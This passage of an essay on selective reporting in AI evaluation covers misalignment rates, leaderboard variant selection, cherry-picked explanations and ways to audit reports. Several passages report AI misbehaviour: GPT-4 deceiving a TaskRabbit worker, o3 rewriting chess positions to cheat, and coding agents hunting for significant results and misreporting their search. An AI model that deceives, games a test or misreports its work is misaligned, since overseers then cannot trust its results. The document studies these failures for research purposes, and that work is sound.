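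Further training can damage a model so that it produces gibberish, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that gibberish and refusals might get low alignment scores without being harmful. The filter sensibly stops incoherent answers from counting as misaligned, but it usually removes them from the denominator as well. If 40 of 100 answers are incoherent and 12 of the coherent ones are misaligned, the rate is 12 per cent of all answers or 20 per cent of coherent answers.

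*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, gives enough detail to calculate both percentages. The researchers trained a model on aesthetic preferences and collected 150 answers to each of eight questions, for a total of 1,200. The judge classified 918 answers as coherent, and 54 of those as misaligned. The paper reports the misaligned share of coherent answers, which is 5.88 per cent. The share of all answers is 4.5 per cent. The gap is modest because most answers were coherent, and it would grow if a training method damaged the model more and left fewer coherent answers.

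Keeping every answer in the denominator can also mislead, by making a failed repair look successful. Suppose researchers try to repair the first model, which gave 12 misaligned answers out of 60 coherent ones, and the repair reduces most of its answers to gibberish. Only 10 of its 100 answers are now coherent, and 2 of those are misaligned. Misalignment has fallen from 12 to 2 per cent of all answers, but it is still 20 per cent of coherent answers. Reporting the number of coherent answers alongside both rates prevents either mistake.

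Some studies apply several filters in a row. The code for *Conditional misalignment* (2026) first removes answers that consist of program code or recipes, depending on the experiment, because the training data contained such material. It then removes answers with a coherence score of 50 or less (99 or less in one variant), and finally any without a numerical alignment score, including refusals. The paper gives the order and the reasons for the main steps. For example, a model that has learned about fish may answer general questions with recipes, which could inflate the misalignment rate. But removing refusals raises the rate, because a refusal is not a misaligned answer.

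The exact thresholds matter more than you might expect on a scale from 0 to 100. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the judge in his experiments used only about ten different alignment scores, so a threshold of 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. A small change in the threshold might reclassify no answers or a large group at once. Domingues and colleagues check whether their ranking of models survives such changes by trying all 15 combinations of three coherence thresholds and five alignment thresholds.

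The judge can also miss misaligned answers. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), people rated 320 answers without knowing which experimental condition each came from. The judge flagged about 85 per cent of the answers that these raters considered misaligned. In one condition, the misalignment rate was 27.5 per cent according to the judge and 31.3 per cent according to the human ratings.

In the original work, the choice of questions had a larger effect than any of this. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Both results are in their paper. Someone who quotes the 20 per cent without mentioning the selection presents a rate for eight revealing questions as the model's general rate.

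### Unpublished variants and missing benchmarks

Developers often build several versions of a model before choosing one to release. If they test all of them on the same leaderboard and publish only the best score, outsiders don't see the other scores.

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by user votes. A user enters a prompt and picks the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many private variants there without having to publish the results. The paper counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for vision models. According to its conference abstract, a provider that tested 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

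Choosing the best of several scores introduces a bias even if the variants are identical. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote, and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues write this as

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ],

where β̂ₖ is the measured strength of variant k and N, the number of variants, is at least two. To test it, they submitted the same version of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the company Cohere, twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

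LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the two identical entries have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who keeps only the higher score is exploiting that noise. The intervals in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11. If errors of that size are independent and roughly normal, the best of 27 identical variants would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

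LMArena has a stronger argument about how long the bias lasts. Once a developer has chosen a variant, new users keep voting on it, and their votes aren't affected by the earlier luck. LMArena estimates that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as more votes arrive. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in a simulation, but LMArena dismisses it because the size of the gain depended on a spread between variants that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Their paper also reports those gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The simulation shows how the bias can arise but is poor evidence of how much any real developer gained.

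If the variants really differ, some of the advantage will remain however many new votes are added. LMArena sees this as a benefit, since the leaderboard has helped the developer find its best model. That view is reasonable if the score is used only to show that the released variant does well on Chatbot Arena, but less reasonable if people treat it as a fair comparison of two developers' methods when one chose from 27 candidates and the other submitted a single model. Singh and colleagues also say there was no guarantee that the variant on the leaderboard matched the one available to customers.

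The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say that only a few preferred developers benefited from an unstated policy. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, as several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. In its September 2025 policy, LMArena limits the leaderboard to generally available models and says it now logs changes of method publicly. Readers would still need the number of variants behind each score to judge how much selection took place.

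Developers can also leave out whole benchmarks. If a developer compares its model with an equally good one on 20 benchmarks, its model will come out ahead on about 10 by luck. A table of only those 10 would show it winning every time. Leech and colleagues call this benchmark hacking, and describe a similar trick in which researchers keep choosing subsets of one benchmark until their model wins. They also note that the software used to run a benchmark can change the score, as when an early Llama model scored about 30 per cent lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with one evaluation program than with others. A developer that tries several programs can report whichever result is most flattering.

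Mentioning a benchmark that didn't work out takes little space. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured emergent misalignment with the usual eight questions. They report that they also tried StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, and that it did not show a strong effect. They suggest that emergent misalignment mainly makes models give harmful answers to harmless questions and leaves their answers to harmful questions largely unchanged. Without this result, readers might have assumed that the training made the model worse on both kinds of question.

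### Anecdotes and complete records

Some of the best-known claims about AI behaviour rest on a single striking transcript, with no report of how often the behaviour occurs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises this habit in research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

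The ape researchers watched their animals for years and wrote down the most impressive things the animals did. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. This could have been a new name for the swan, or just one sign for the water and another for the bird. To tell which, a reader would want to know how often Washoe combined two signs and how often the combination made no sense. The researchers did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

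Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first believed that chimpanzees could learn language. He named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. But he decided to document every interaction between Nim and his trainers so that he could count the signs and analyse them statistically. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, but they were repeated demands for an orange, with no grammatical structure. Terrace concluded that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for ape language research collapsed.

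The complete record corrected Terrace's interpretation in two ways. It included all the unimpressive signs, so one could calculate how often Nim produced anything resembling a sentence. It also included what the trainers did just before each impressive sign, which revealed prompting and changed how to interpret the successes. A larger random sample of Nim's signs would have helped estimate the rate, but it would not have revealed the prompting unless it also showed the trainers.

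Summerfield and colleagues describe a similar gap in a story about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model had tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and had deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and had to operate the website because the model couldn't browse. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

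A count is not enough if the category is too broad. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence of cheating, while DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although it might also just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who give examples of a behaviour also report how often and in what circumstances it occurs, and compare it with a suitable control condition.

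One objection is that this asks too much of red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately search for a model's failures. If they find one real violation of the developer's rules, it is still a violation even if the model behaved well in a control condition. People who make this objection accept that controls are essential for claims about how likely a model is to misbehave, because researchers can get a model to do almost anything by telling it to. Controls also matter for claims about ability when the model could have succeeded by luck.

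Summerfield and colleagues anticipate part of this reply with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. They say we can't tell whether the player is cheating or made a mistake until we know whether it happens repeatedly. Repetition does matter for judging the player's character, but a developer with millions of users may want to know about a single dangerous answer whatever caused it. The reply therefore seems correct for red-teaming, as long as researchers claim only that the failure occurred. To call the failure scheming, they need to rule out an accident or an instruction in the prompt, which takes repetition and controls.

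Even the narrow claim depends on a complete record of the one case. In the TaskRabbit story, that record would have to include every message from the researcher. If the researcher told GPT-4 to pretend to be human, the lie would show that the model could deceive someone on request, but it would not be evidence that the model deceives people on its own initiative.

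## Judging selection from the report and its stated procedure

Few readers will ever have anything like Terrace's videos. Most have only the report, its description of the procedure and sometimes the code. With these they can catch contradictions and occasionally prove that the researchers passed over an output they should have chosen under their own rule, but they can almost never show that the researchers left nothing out.

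### Signs inside a report

If researchers report that an agent deleted its logs "in several runs", the reader needs to know whether that means several out of ten or several out of ten thousand. The researchers may have left out the total without meaning to mislead, because they wrote up a case that struck them and never counted the rest. Without that total, the statement supports only the claim that the agent can delete its logs.

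Sample sizes that change from one figure to the next are easier to follow up. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that coding models try to fix, but developers have often reported scores on fewer. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, gives 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Epoch runs 484. The counts differ because some tasks need network access or incompatible software versions, so they don't run reliably on every evaluator's machines.

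Readers can calculate the largest effect a gap like this could have on a score by assuming the worst about the missing results. If a model solved all 484 of Epoch's tasks and would have failed the other 16, its score on the full set would be 3.2 points lower. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect, because models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. It calculates that leaving out the 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent. By the same reasoning, if one figure includes 400 runs and the next omits 60 of them, the difference could be as large as 15 points, which is enough to justify emailing the researchers.

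Simple arithmetic sometimes exposes an exclusion that the report doesn't mention. Suppose a report says that a model attempted 500 tasks once each and scored 61.3 per cent. That score is impossible, because 306 successes give 61.2 per cent and 307 give 61.4. But 300 successes out of 489 do round to 61.3, so the researchers may have dropped 11 tasks. They may also have averaged several runs and forgotten to say so.

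Kovács and Fazekas (2023) present *mlscorecheck*, software that does a more thorough version of this check for classifiers. In their example, a classifier correctly labels 81 of 100 positive items and 850 of 1,000 negative items. Its accuracy is 0.8464, its sensitivity (the share of positives it finds) is 0.81, and its F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, is 0.4894. The software searches for any pair of counts, correct positives and correct negatives, that would produce all three scores. It finds none if the accuracy is changed to 0.8474 and the other two scores stay the same.

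In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) explain that if this test finds an inconsistency, either the scores or the user's assumptions about the experimental set-up must be wrong. They had used an earlier version on more than 100 papers about finding blood vessels in images of the retina, and concluded that most of the papers ranked algorithms by figures that weren't comparable. But a report can pass the test and still be selective. If researchers train a classifier with ten random seeds and publish only the best run, its scores will be consistent because they are real.

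A metric or model that appears in only one figure might have looked bad in the others. In 2025, xAI published a chart of Grok 3's results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. According to Inside Telecom's *xAI’s Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks*, OpenAI pointed out that the chart omitted the consensus@64 score for its own model, o3-mini-high. Consensus@64 gives a model 64 attempts at each problem and takes the most common answer. When only first attempts counted, o3-mini-high did better than both versions of Grok 3. The omission came to light because OpenAI knew about the missing score and had a motive to mention it. No rival has both that knowledge and that motive when a developer leaves out a bad result for its own model.

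Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Running a model 64 times per problem is expensive, and a rival may never have published the figure. Developers also retire benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because they increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. Someone who compared only the model reports from before and after would not know why the benchmark had disappeared.

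All these signs are weak evidence, partly because they are so common. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, they had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' contained 16.6 per cent of them on average. Some of the gaps may have arisen when results were collected from leaderboards. But if nearly every result lacks a setting, a missing setting can't distinguish selective reports from the rest.

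*Evaluation Cards* is also inconsistent, reporting 101,843 results and 10 interviews in its abstract but 101,955 results and 12 interviews in its body. The database is still growing, so the abstract probably gives an older count. The difference of 112 results is too small to affect the findings.

### Cherry-picking as a departure from a ranking

To do more than suspect selective reporting, a reader needs to know what the researchers should have reported. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a model to reach another decision.

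In their example, Bob uses a model to decide on loans and rejects Alice. He tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This sounds reasonable to Alice, who gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is successful. But Bob had generated another explanation, that the model would have accepted her if she had been a man. He had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, yet he gave Alice the one that changes two features and withheld the one that changes only one.

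The definition starts from everything Bob could have reported. Let x be Alice's data, F the set of models Bob considered, and M the set of methods he considered for generating explanations. Applying a method m to a model f gives one explanation, m_f(x), and the admissible explanations are

E(x) = {m_f(x) : f ∈ F, m ∈ M}.

If a method involves chance, each random seed counts as a separate method. A utility function u(x, e) scores each explanation e, for example by how few features e changes. The scores rank the explanations, and a fixed rule breaks ties. A reported explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first.

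Motive is irrelevant, as with selective reporting, so an explanation that came second because of a software bug would also count as cherry-picked. The definition assumes that Bob chose a sound utility function independently of the results. Otherwise he could say that his real utility function penalised any mention of gender, and his answer to Alice would rank first.

That assumption is hard to enforce, because an outsider sees only the utility function that Bob chooses to disclose. Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. The model would accept any of these five altered versions of her:

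| Version | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | man | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | woman | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | €26,000 | woman | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | man | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | man | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

Version A changes the fewest features, but it reveals that gender matters. Bob would rather report C, so he looks for a utility function that puts C first and finds the one shown in the last column. This function rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1 across the values in the example, then measures each version's straight-line distance from the applicant. Distance is a standard criterion, and anyone who checks C against it will find that Bob followed his stated rule.

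The margin is small and depends on the scaling. If Bob had measured income on a scale from zero to €100,000 and left the other scales unchanged, A would have been closest. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance", in which the provider withholds part of the real procedure and discloses a plausible substitute.

### Three levels of access

What an auditor can detect depends on what she can see. With full procedural access, she has the stated models, methods, seeds and utility function, and can rerun everything. With partial access, she lacks some of these, perhaps because the model is private or nobody fixed the seeds. With explanation-only access, she has only the explanations, as when rejected applicants pool their letters. Even full access covers only what Bob says he did, and he could have tried three other models without mentioning them.

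Hinns and colleagues tested full access on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. Bob uses one random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and runs the program DiCE with ten seeds to get ten explanations for each person. He secretly avoids explanations that change a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When Bob says he chose the explanation with the shortest distance, Alice, now the auditor, recomputes the distances for ten people and finds that some of his choices were not the closest.

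Bob is harder to catch when he says that he chose the explanation with the fewest changes. Alice finds no discrepancy among the first ten people. The number of changes is a small whole number, so explanations often tie for the fewest, and Bob can usually pick an inoffensive one from among them. Among the first 100 people, however, 8 of his explanations change more features than necessary, and any one of these shows that he didn't follow his stated rule. If Alice had picked ten of the 100 at random, she would have had about a 42 per cent chance of missing all eight. With a discrepancy rate of 8 per cent in a large population, she would need to check 36 people for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one discrepancy.

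If Alice doesn't have the seeds, she can't reconstruct Bob's ten candidates and can only check whether his explanations look worse than usual. To test this, Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 different seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation method, once with all features available and once with the sensitive ones off limits, for 200 runs in total. For each run, they calculated the average number of features changed for the same 500 people.

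In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run scored better than the unrestricted one. This can happen because the version of DiCE used does not search very thoroughly. It changes one feature at random, then two, and so on, and stops as soon as the decision changes. Excluding some features can steer it away from pointless changes. The choice between versions of DiCE mattered even more than the choice of seed.

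Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. This seems right for an auditor who sees one run, which is the usual situation, but less so for one who can see many of Bob's runs. If the restricted version did worse in all of the other 75 pairs, the restriction clearly worsens results on average, and an auditor with 100 runs would notice. The experiment used only one dataset and one family of methods, so other combinations could be easier or harder to audit.

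Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable with explanation-only access if the models, methods and utility function are unrestricted. Some conceivable model and method would produce any given explanation, so every explanation is admissible. To clear Bob, Alice would have to establish that none of them ranks above the one he reported, and in general no finite procedure can do this. The result depends partly on how broadly "admissible" is defined. If every conceivable explanation counts, a better one will usually exist in principle, but Alice can't infer from this which explanations Bob actually had.

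Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of distinct explanations for one person is usually finite, though enormous. This makes it possible in principle to detect cherry-picking. If someone finds an admissible explanation that scores higher than Bob's, a single comparison proves that he cherry-picked. Proving that he didn't is much harder, because Alice has to compare his explanation with every admissible alternative.

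She has another option if Bob claims to have used a simple model, such as a linear one, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose he tells a rejected woman that she needed to earn more than €50,000, and a rejected man that he needed to earn less. A linear model gives income the same weight for everyone, so a higher income can't help one applicant and hurt the other. At least one of the explanations must have come from something other than a linear model.

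Hinns and colleagues generalise this using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of data points that a family of models can label in every possible way. If the reported explanations together imply a decision rule too complex for the stated family, the stated procedure can't have produced all of them. As with the impossible accuracy score, this proves that Bob's description is wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't show which explanation he held back. This test is also little help with large neural networks, because they can represent extremely complex rules. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the procedure in advance rather than detecting cherry-picking afterwards.

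### From loan decisions to transcripts and readouts

Hinns and colleagues did not study language models, so applying their results to transcripts and interpretability readouts is an inference. The prompt would correspond to Alice's data, and the transcript or readout to the explanation. The admissible set would contain everything the researchers could have reported from the models, prompts, layers, tools and seeds they considered.

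A published result can be reproducible even if the report omits other results. If researchers try 40 prompts and publish one with its code and seed, anyone can rerun that prompt. A successful reproduction confirms that the output is real but does not show what happened with the other 39 prompts.

The ranking is harder to apply to reports on language models, because they seldom state a rule for choosing examples that another person could follow. Terms such as "illustrative" and "particularly clear" don't put transcripts in a definite order, so nobody can show that a different transcript should have come first. If a report instead describes its example as "the shortest complete transcript", a reader could refute that by finding a shorter complete one.

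A report can also follow its selection rule exactly and still mislead. The twenty texts behind the deception label were the twenty with the highest activations, so by Hinns and colleagues' definition nobody cherry-picked them, even though the lentil soup example was missing. Their definition covers departures from a rule, but not rules that themselves favour the interpretation.

Claims that the examples are typical are about rates, so the auditor can't settle them with a single example, but she doesn't have to examine every possible transcript either. If she runs the stated procedure 100 times and the agent never deletes a file, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it does so in less than 3 per cent of runs, however many transcripts are possible. Language models may therefore be easier to audit for claims about frequency than the undetectability result suggests, provided that outsiders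 can run the stated procedure and the claim doesn't extend to other prompts.

An output counts as a witness only if it comes from the procedure in the report. The logit lens is a fixed calculation, so with an open model it should give the same readout for the same input every time, apart from small numerical differences. A printed readout that nobody can reproduce therefore contradicts the report, much as Bob's two letters contradict his claim to use a linear model. A natural language autoencoder samples its wording at random, so a different description doesn't contradict the report. With a closed model, outsiders may not be testing the same system. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to choose even numbers did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface, so an odd number there wouldn't show that the original result was selectively reported.

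### Tests across many studies

Selection may be detectable across a whole literature even when it can't be detected in a single report. Fields such as medicine, psychology and economics have several tests for this, all of which need many results on roughly the same question.

A funnel plot shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Small studies scatter widely around the true effect and large ones stay close to it, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If researchers did not publish the small studies with disappointing results, one of the funnel's corners will be empty. The same gap can appear if the effect really is larger in small studies, perhaps because they treat patients more intensively.

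A funnel plot needs a standard error for each result and a good mixture of large and small studies. AI benchmarks rarely provide that mixture. Nearly everyone who uses SWE-bench Verified runs between 477 and 500 tasks, so a score of around 50 per cent from a single run has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The results would all lie at about the same height on the plot and would not form a funnel.

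A test for excess significance compares the number of statistically significant results with the number expected. If 20 studies each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting an effect, about 10 should find it. Luck alone would produce 18 or more successes only about once in 5,000 times, so if 18 studies find the effect, probably some failures are missing or some researchers adjusted their analyses until they found the effect. The test needs every study's sample size and a credible estimate of the true effect. An estimate from the same selective literature will probably be too high, which makes the number of successes look less surprising than it is.

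The p-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in 2014, uses only significant results, which by convention are those with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. If there is no effect, the significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and if there is a real one, they should bunch near 0. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one crosses the threshold. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) derives conditions that the curve should meet if there is no p-hacking, one of which is that it never rises as p increases.

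The p-curve is much less informative about studies that nobody published. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) uses Bayes' law to describe the effect of publication. If g(p) is the distribution of p-values across all studies, the distribution across published studies is

g(p) × Pr(published | p) / Pr(published).

Suppose journals publish every result with a p-value below 0.05 and reject all others. Every significant result is then equally likely to be published, so the curve of their p-values keeps its shape and can look normal even if most studies are unpublished. If journals also prefer smaller p-values among the significant results, the curve becomes steeper. According to the paper, p-hacking and publication bias generally can't be told apart without further assumptions.

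*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that the distribution of test statistics can show no sign of p-hacking even when it has occurred. When the true effects differ enough between studies, no test has any local power, the ability to detect small amounts of p-hacking.

Caliper tests compare the number of results that just reach statistical significance with the number that just miss it. A narrower band around the threshold makes an imbalance more convincing but contains fewer results. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), the standard band around the usual threshold contained only three estimates. The reported figures imply that one was significant and two were not. The paper found little consistent evidence of bunching at any width and describes its p-curve as "structurally uninformative".

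AI research seldom supplies enough data even for a disappointing result like that one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A case study of one feature in a network may have no p-value. Independent measurements of the same thing are also scarce. Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark in Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2 per cent had a score reported by only one party. Pooling different models, prompts and software would give a larger sample, but the true effects would then vary, and p-hacking is hardest to detect when they do.

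Several parties had reported scores for the remaining 1.8 per cent, or about 900 pairs, which allows a cruder comparison. In 7.2 per cent of these pairs, the parties' scores differed by more than a 5 per cent threshold. Among 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 51.9 per cent differed by more than the threshold. The introduction to *Evaluation Cards* mentions only the 51.9 per cent figure, so a reader who stopped there would think disagreement much more common than the 7.2 per cent figure suggests. The threshold does not account for sampling error, and the parties may have used different settings, so disagreement alone is not a sign of selection.

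Differences that consistently favoured developers would be more suspicious. If developers' own scores were higher than outsiders' in 17 out of 20 comparisons, luck would be a poor explanation, since it would produce a result at least that lopsided in their favour in only about one in 800 sets of 20 comparisons. Selection could be the cause, but so could developers' knowledge of how to get the best out of their own models, and readers can't separate the two explanations using the published scores alone.

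## Checking a report against logs, reruns and random samples

A reader who has only the report can rarely confirm that nothing is missing. If the model is available, she can learn much more by rerunning the stated procedure to see what it usually produces. If the researchers share their logs, she can also read the outputs they left out. She could use a plan written before the study to see which results the report should include, but a plan is the hardest of these to get because nobody can write one afterwards.

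### Running the procedure again

Suppose a report claims that a coding agent asks for permission before it deletes files. It prints 12 transcripts in which the agent does so and describes them as a random selection. Before running anything, a sceptical reader writes down that a transcript is anomalous if the agent runs a delete command before the user has agreed, unless the agent created the file during the run. She then runs the report's stated procedure 100 times, shuffles the new transcripts together with the 12 published ones, and gives them to a labeller who doesn't know which are which. The labeller finds no anomalies among the published transcripts and 25 among the new ones.

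If the agent really deletes files without asking in 25 per cent of runs, the chance that 12 random transcripts would all fit the claim is 0.75¹², or about 3 per cent. But the 25 per cent is only an estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 35 per cent, and at 17 per cent a random dozen would all fit about one time in nine. Fisher's exact test allows for this error in the rerun. It takes the 112 transcripts and 25 anomalies as given, and calculates the probability that 12 transcripts picked at random from the pile would include no anomalies:

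C(87, 12) / C(112, 12) ≈ 0.04,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the one-sided result. The two-sided version also counts the possibility of surprisingly many anomalies among the published transcripts, and gives about 0.065. The one-sided test is fine as long as the reader decided before the rerun that she was looking only for too few.

So the 12 transcripts probably weren't a random selection. That doesn't count against the interpretation, because an agent that asks first in 75 runs out of 100 does usually ask, and the report's claim may have been no stronger than that. The result could also be due to chance, since someone who checked 50 honest reports of this kind would probably flag one or two.

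The test is nearly useless for a report that prints only a few examples. If a report prints three examples with no anomalies, the anomaly rate would have to be about 63 per cent for that to look suspicious at the usual 5 per cent level, and more reruns would not change this. At an anomaly rate of 10 per cent, the report would have to print 29 examples with no anomalies to reach the same level.

The rerun may also produce no anomalies. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 100 clean runs, the upper limit on the anomaly rate is therefore about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, as given earlier. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

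*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 but warns that seeing no harmful events does not show that a treatment is harmless. It advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for such events. The same question applies to transcripts. If a labeller notices only half of the anomalies, the limit after 100 clean runs rises to about 6 per cent.

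### When the rerun differs from the original

A reader who reruns a study may test a different system under the same model name, and so find anomalies that the original study never produced. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the released weights of four of Meta's Llama models with commercial services that offered those models in summer 2024. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the outputs came from a different distribution than those of the released weights. Providers may compress a model to save money, or train it further, without telling their customers.

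Their statistical test lets readers check this by comparing a sample of outputs from the service with a sample from the reference model. With an average of only ten outputs per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4 per cent against the changes tested. Readers don't have the reference weights for a closed model, but they could use outputs from the original study if the researchers saved them. Even the right weights don't guarantee the same behaviour. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a newer test for substituted models, cites controlled experiments in which the serving software changed a model's outputs although the weights and sampling settings stayed the same.

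Sometimes the original model is no longer available. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied AI systems that carry out research in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. One of the systems wrote its code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired, so they had to use OpenAI's o3-mini instead.

Sampling settings also affect reruns. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. If the researchers used a low temperature and forgot to report it, a reader who uses a higher one will see more unusual outputs and may suspect selection where none took place.

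The labeller is the remaining weak point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity and specificity, which here are the share of anomalous outputs that the labeller flags and the share of fitting outputs that the labeller passes. If both are 90 per cent, the labeller will flag 25 transcripts in 100 when only about 19 are anomalous. The correction is

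true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The reader can estimate both quantities by having people label a sample of the same transcripts. Estimates borrowed from a study of another model may be wrong for this one, because a judge can be more accurate on one model's outputs than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to justify any calibration they share between models.

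Blinding guards against a labeller who hopes to catch the researchers out and might count borderline deletions as anomalies only in the new transcripts. If one person labels all the transcripts without knowing which were published, her mistakes should affect both groups about equally, so the comparison stays fair even if the measured rates are wrong. Using the researchers' own labels for the 12 published transcripts would lose this protection. Blinding can still fail if the labeller recognises the published transcripts, for example because the researchers shortened them.

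### Rerunning an AI researcher

When an AI agent has done the research, a reader can rerun the researcher as well as the experiment. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, turn this into a formal test for agents that analyse data. Such an agent may try several analyses and report the one with the best p-value. They reset it, give it the same prompt with random subsets of the data, and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. From this they estimate

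λ = (how often it chooses the analysis when the p-value is at least as good as the reported one) / (how often it chooses the analysis overall).

If the agent ignores the results when choosing, λ is 1. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.06, because selection doubles the chance of reporting a result that good when there is no effect.

The problem is large, at least when the prompt invites it. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a sound test. The correction brought the rate back to nearly 5 per cent in simulations. The agents varied on real data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis of a well-known minimum wage study. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna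 explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it didn't search for a good result is therefore weak evidence.

The method requires a fixed model and a prompt whose author had not seen the data. If a person read the first results and then told the agent to try something else, the reader can't reproduce that choice.

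### Reading the logs

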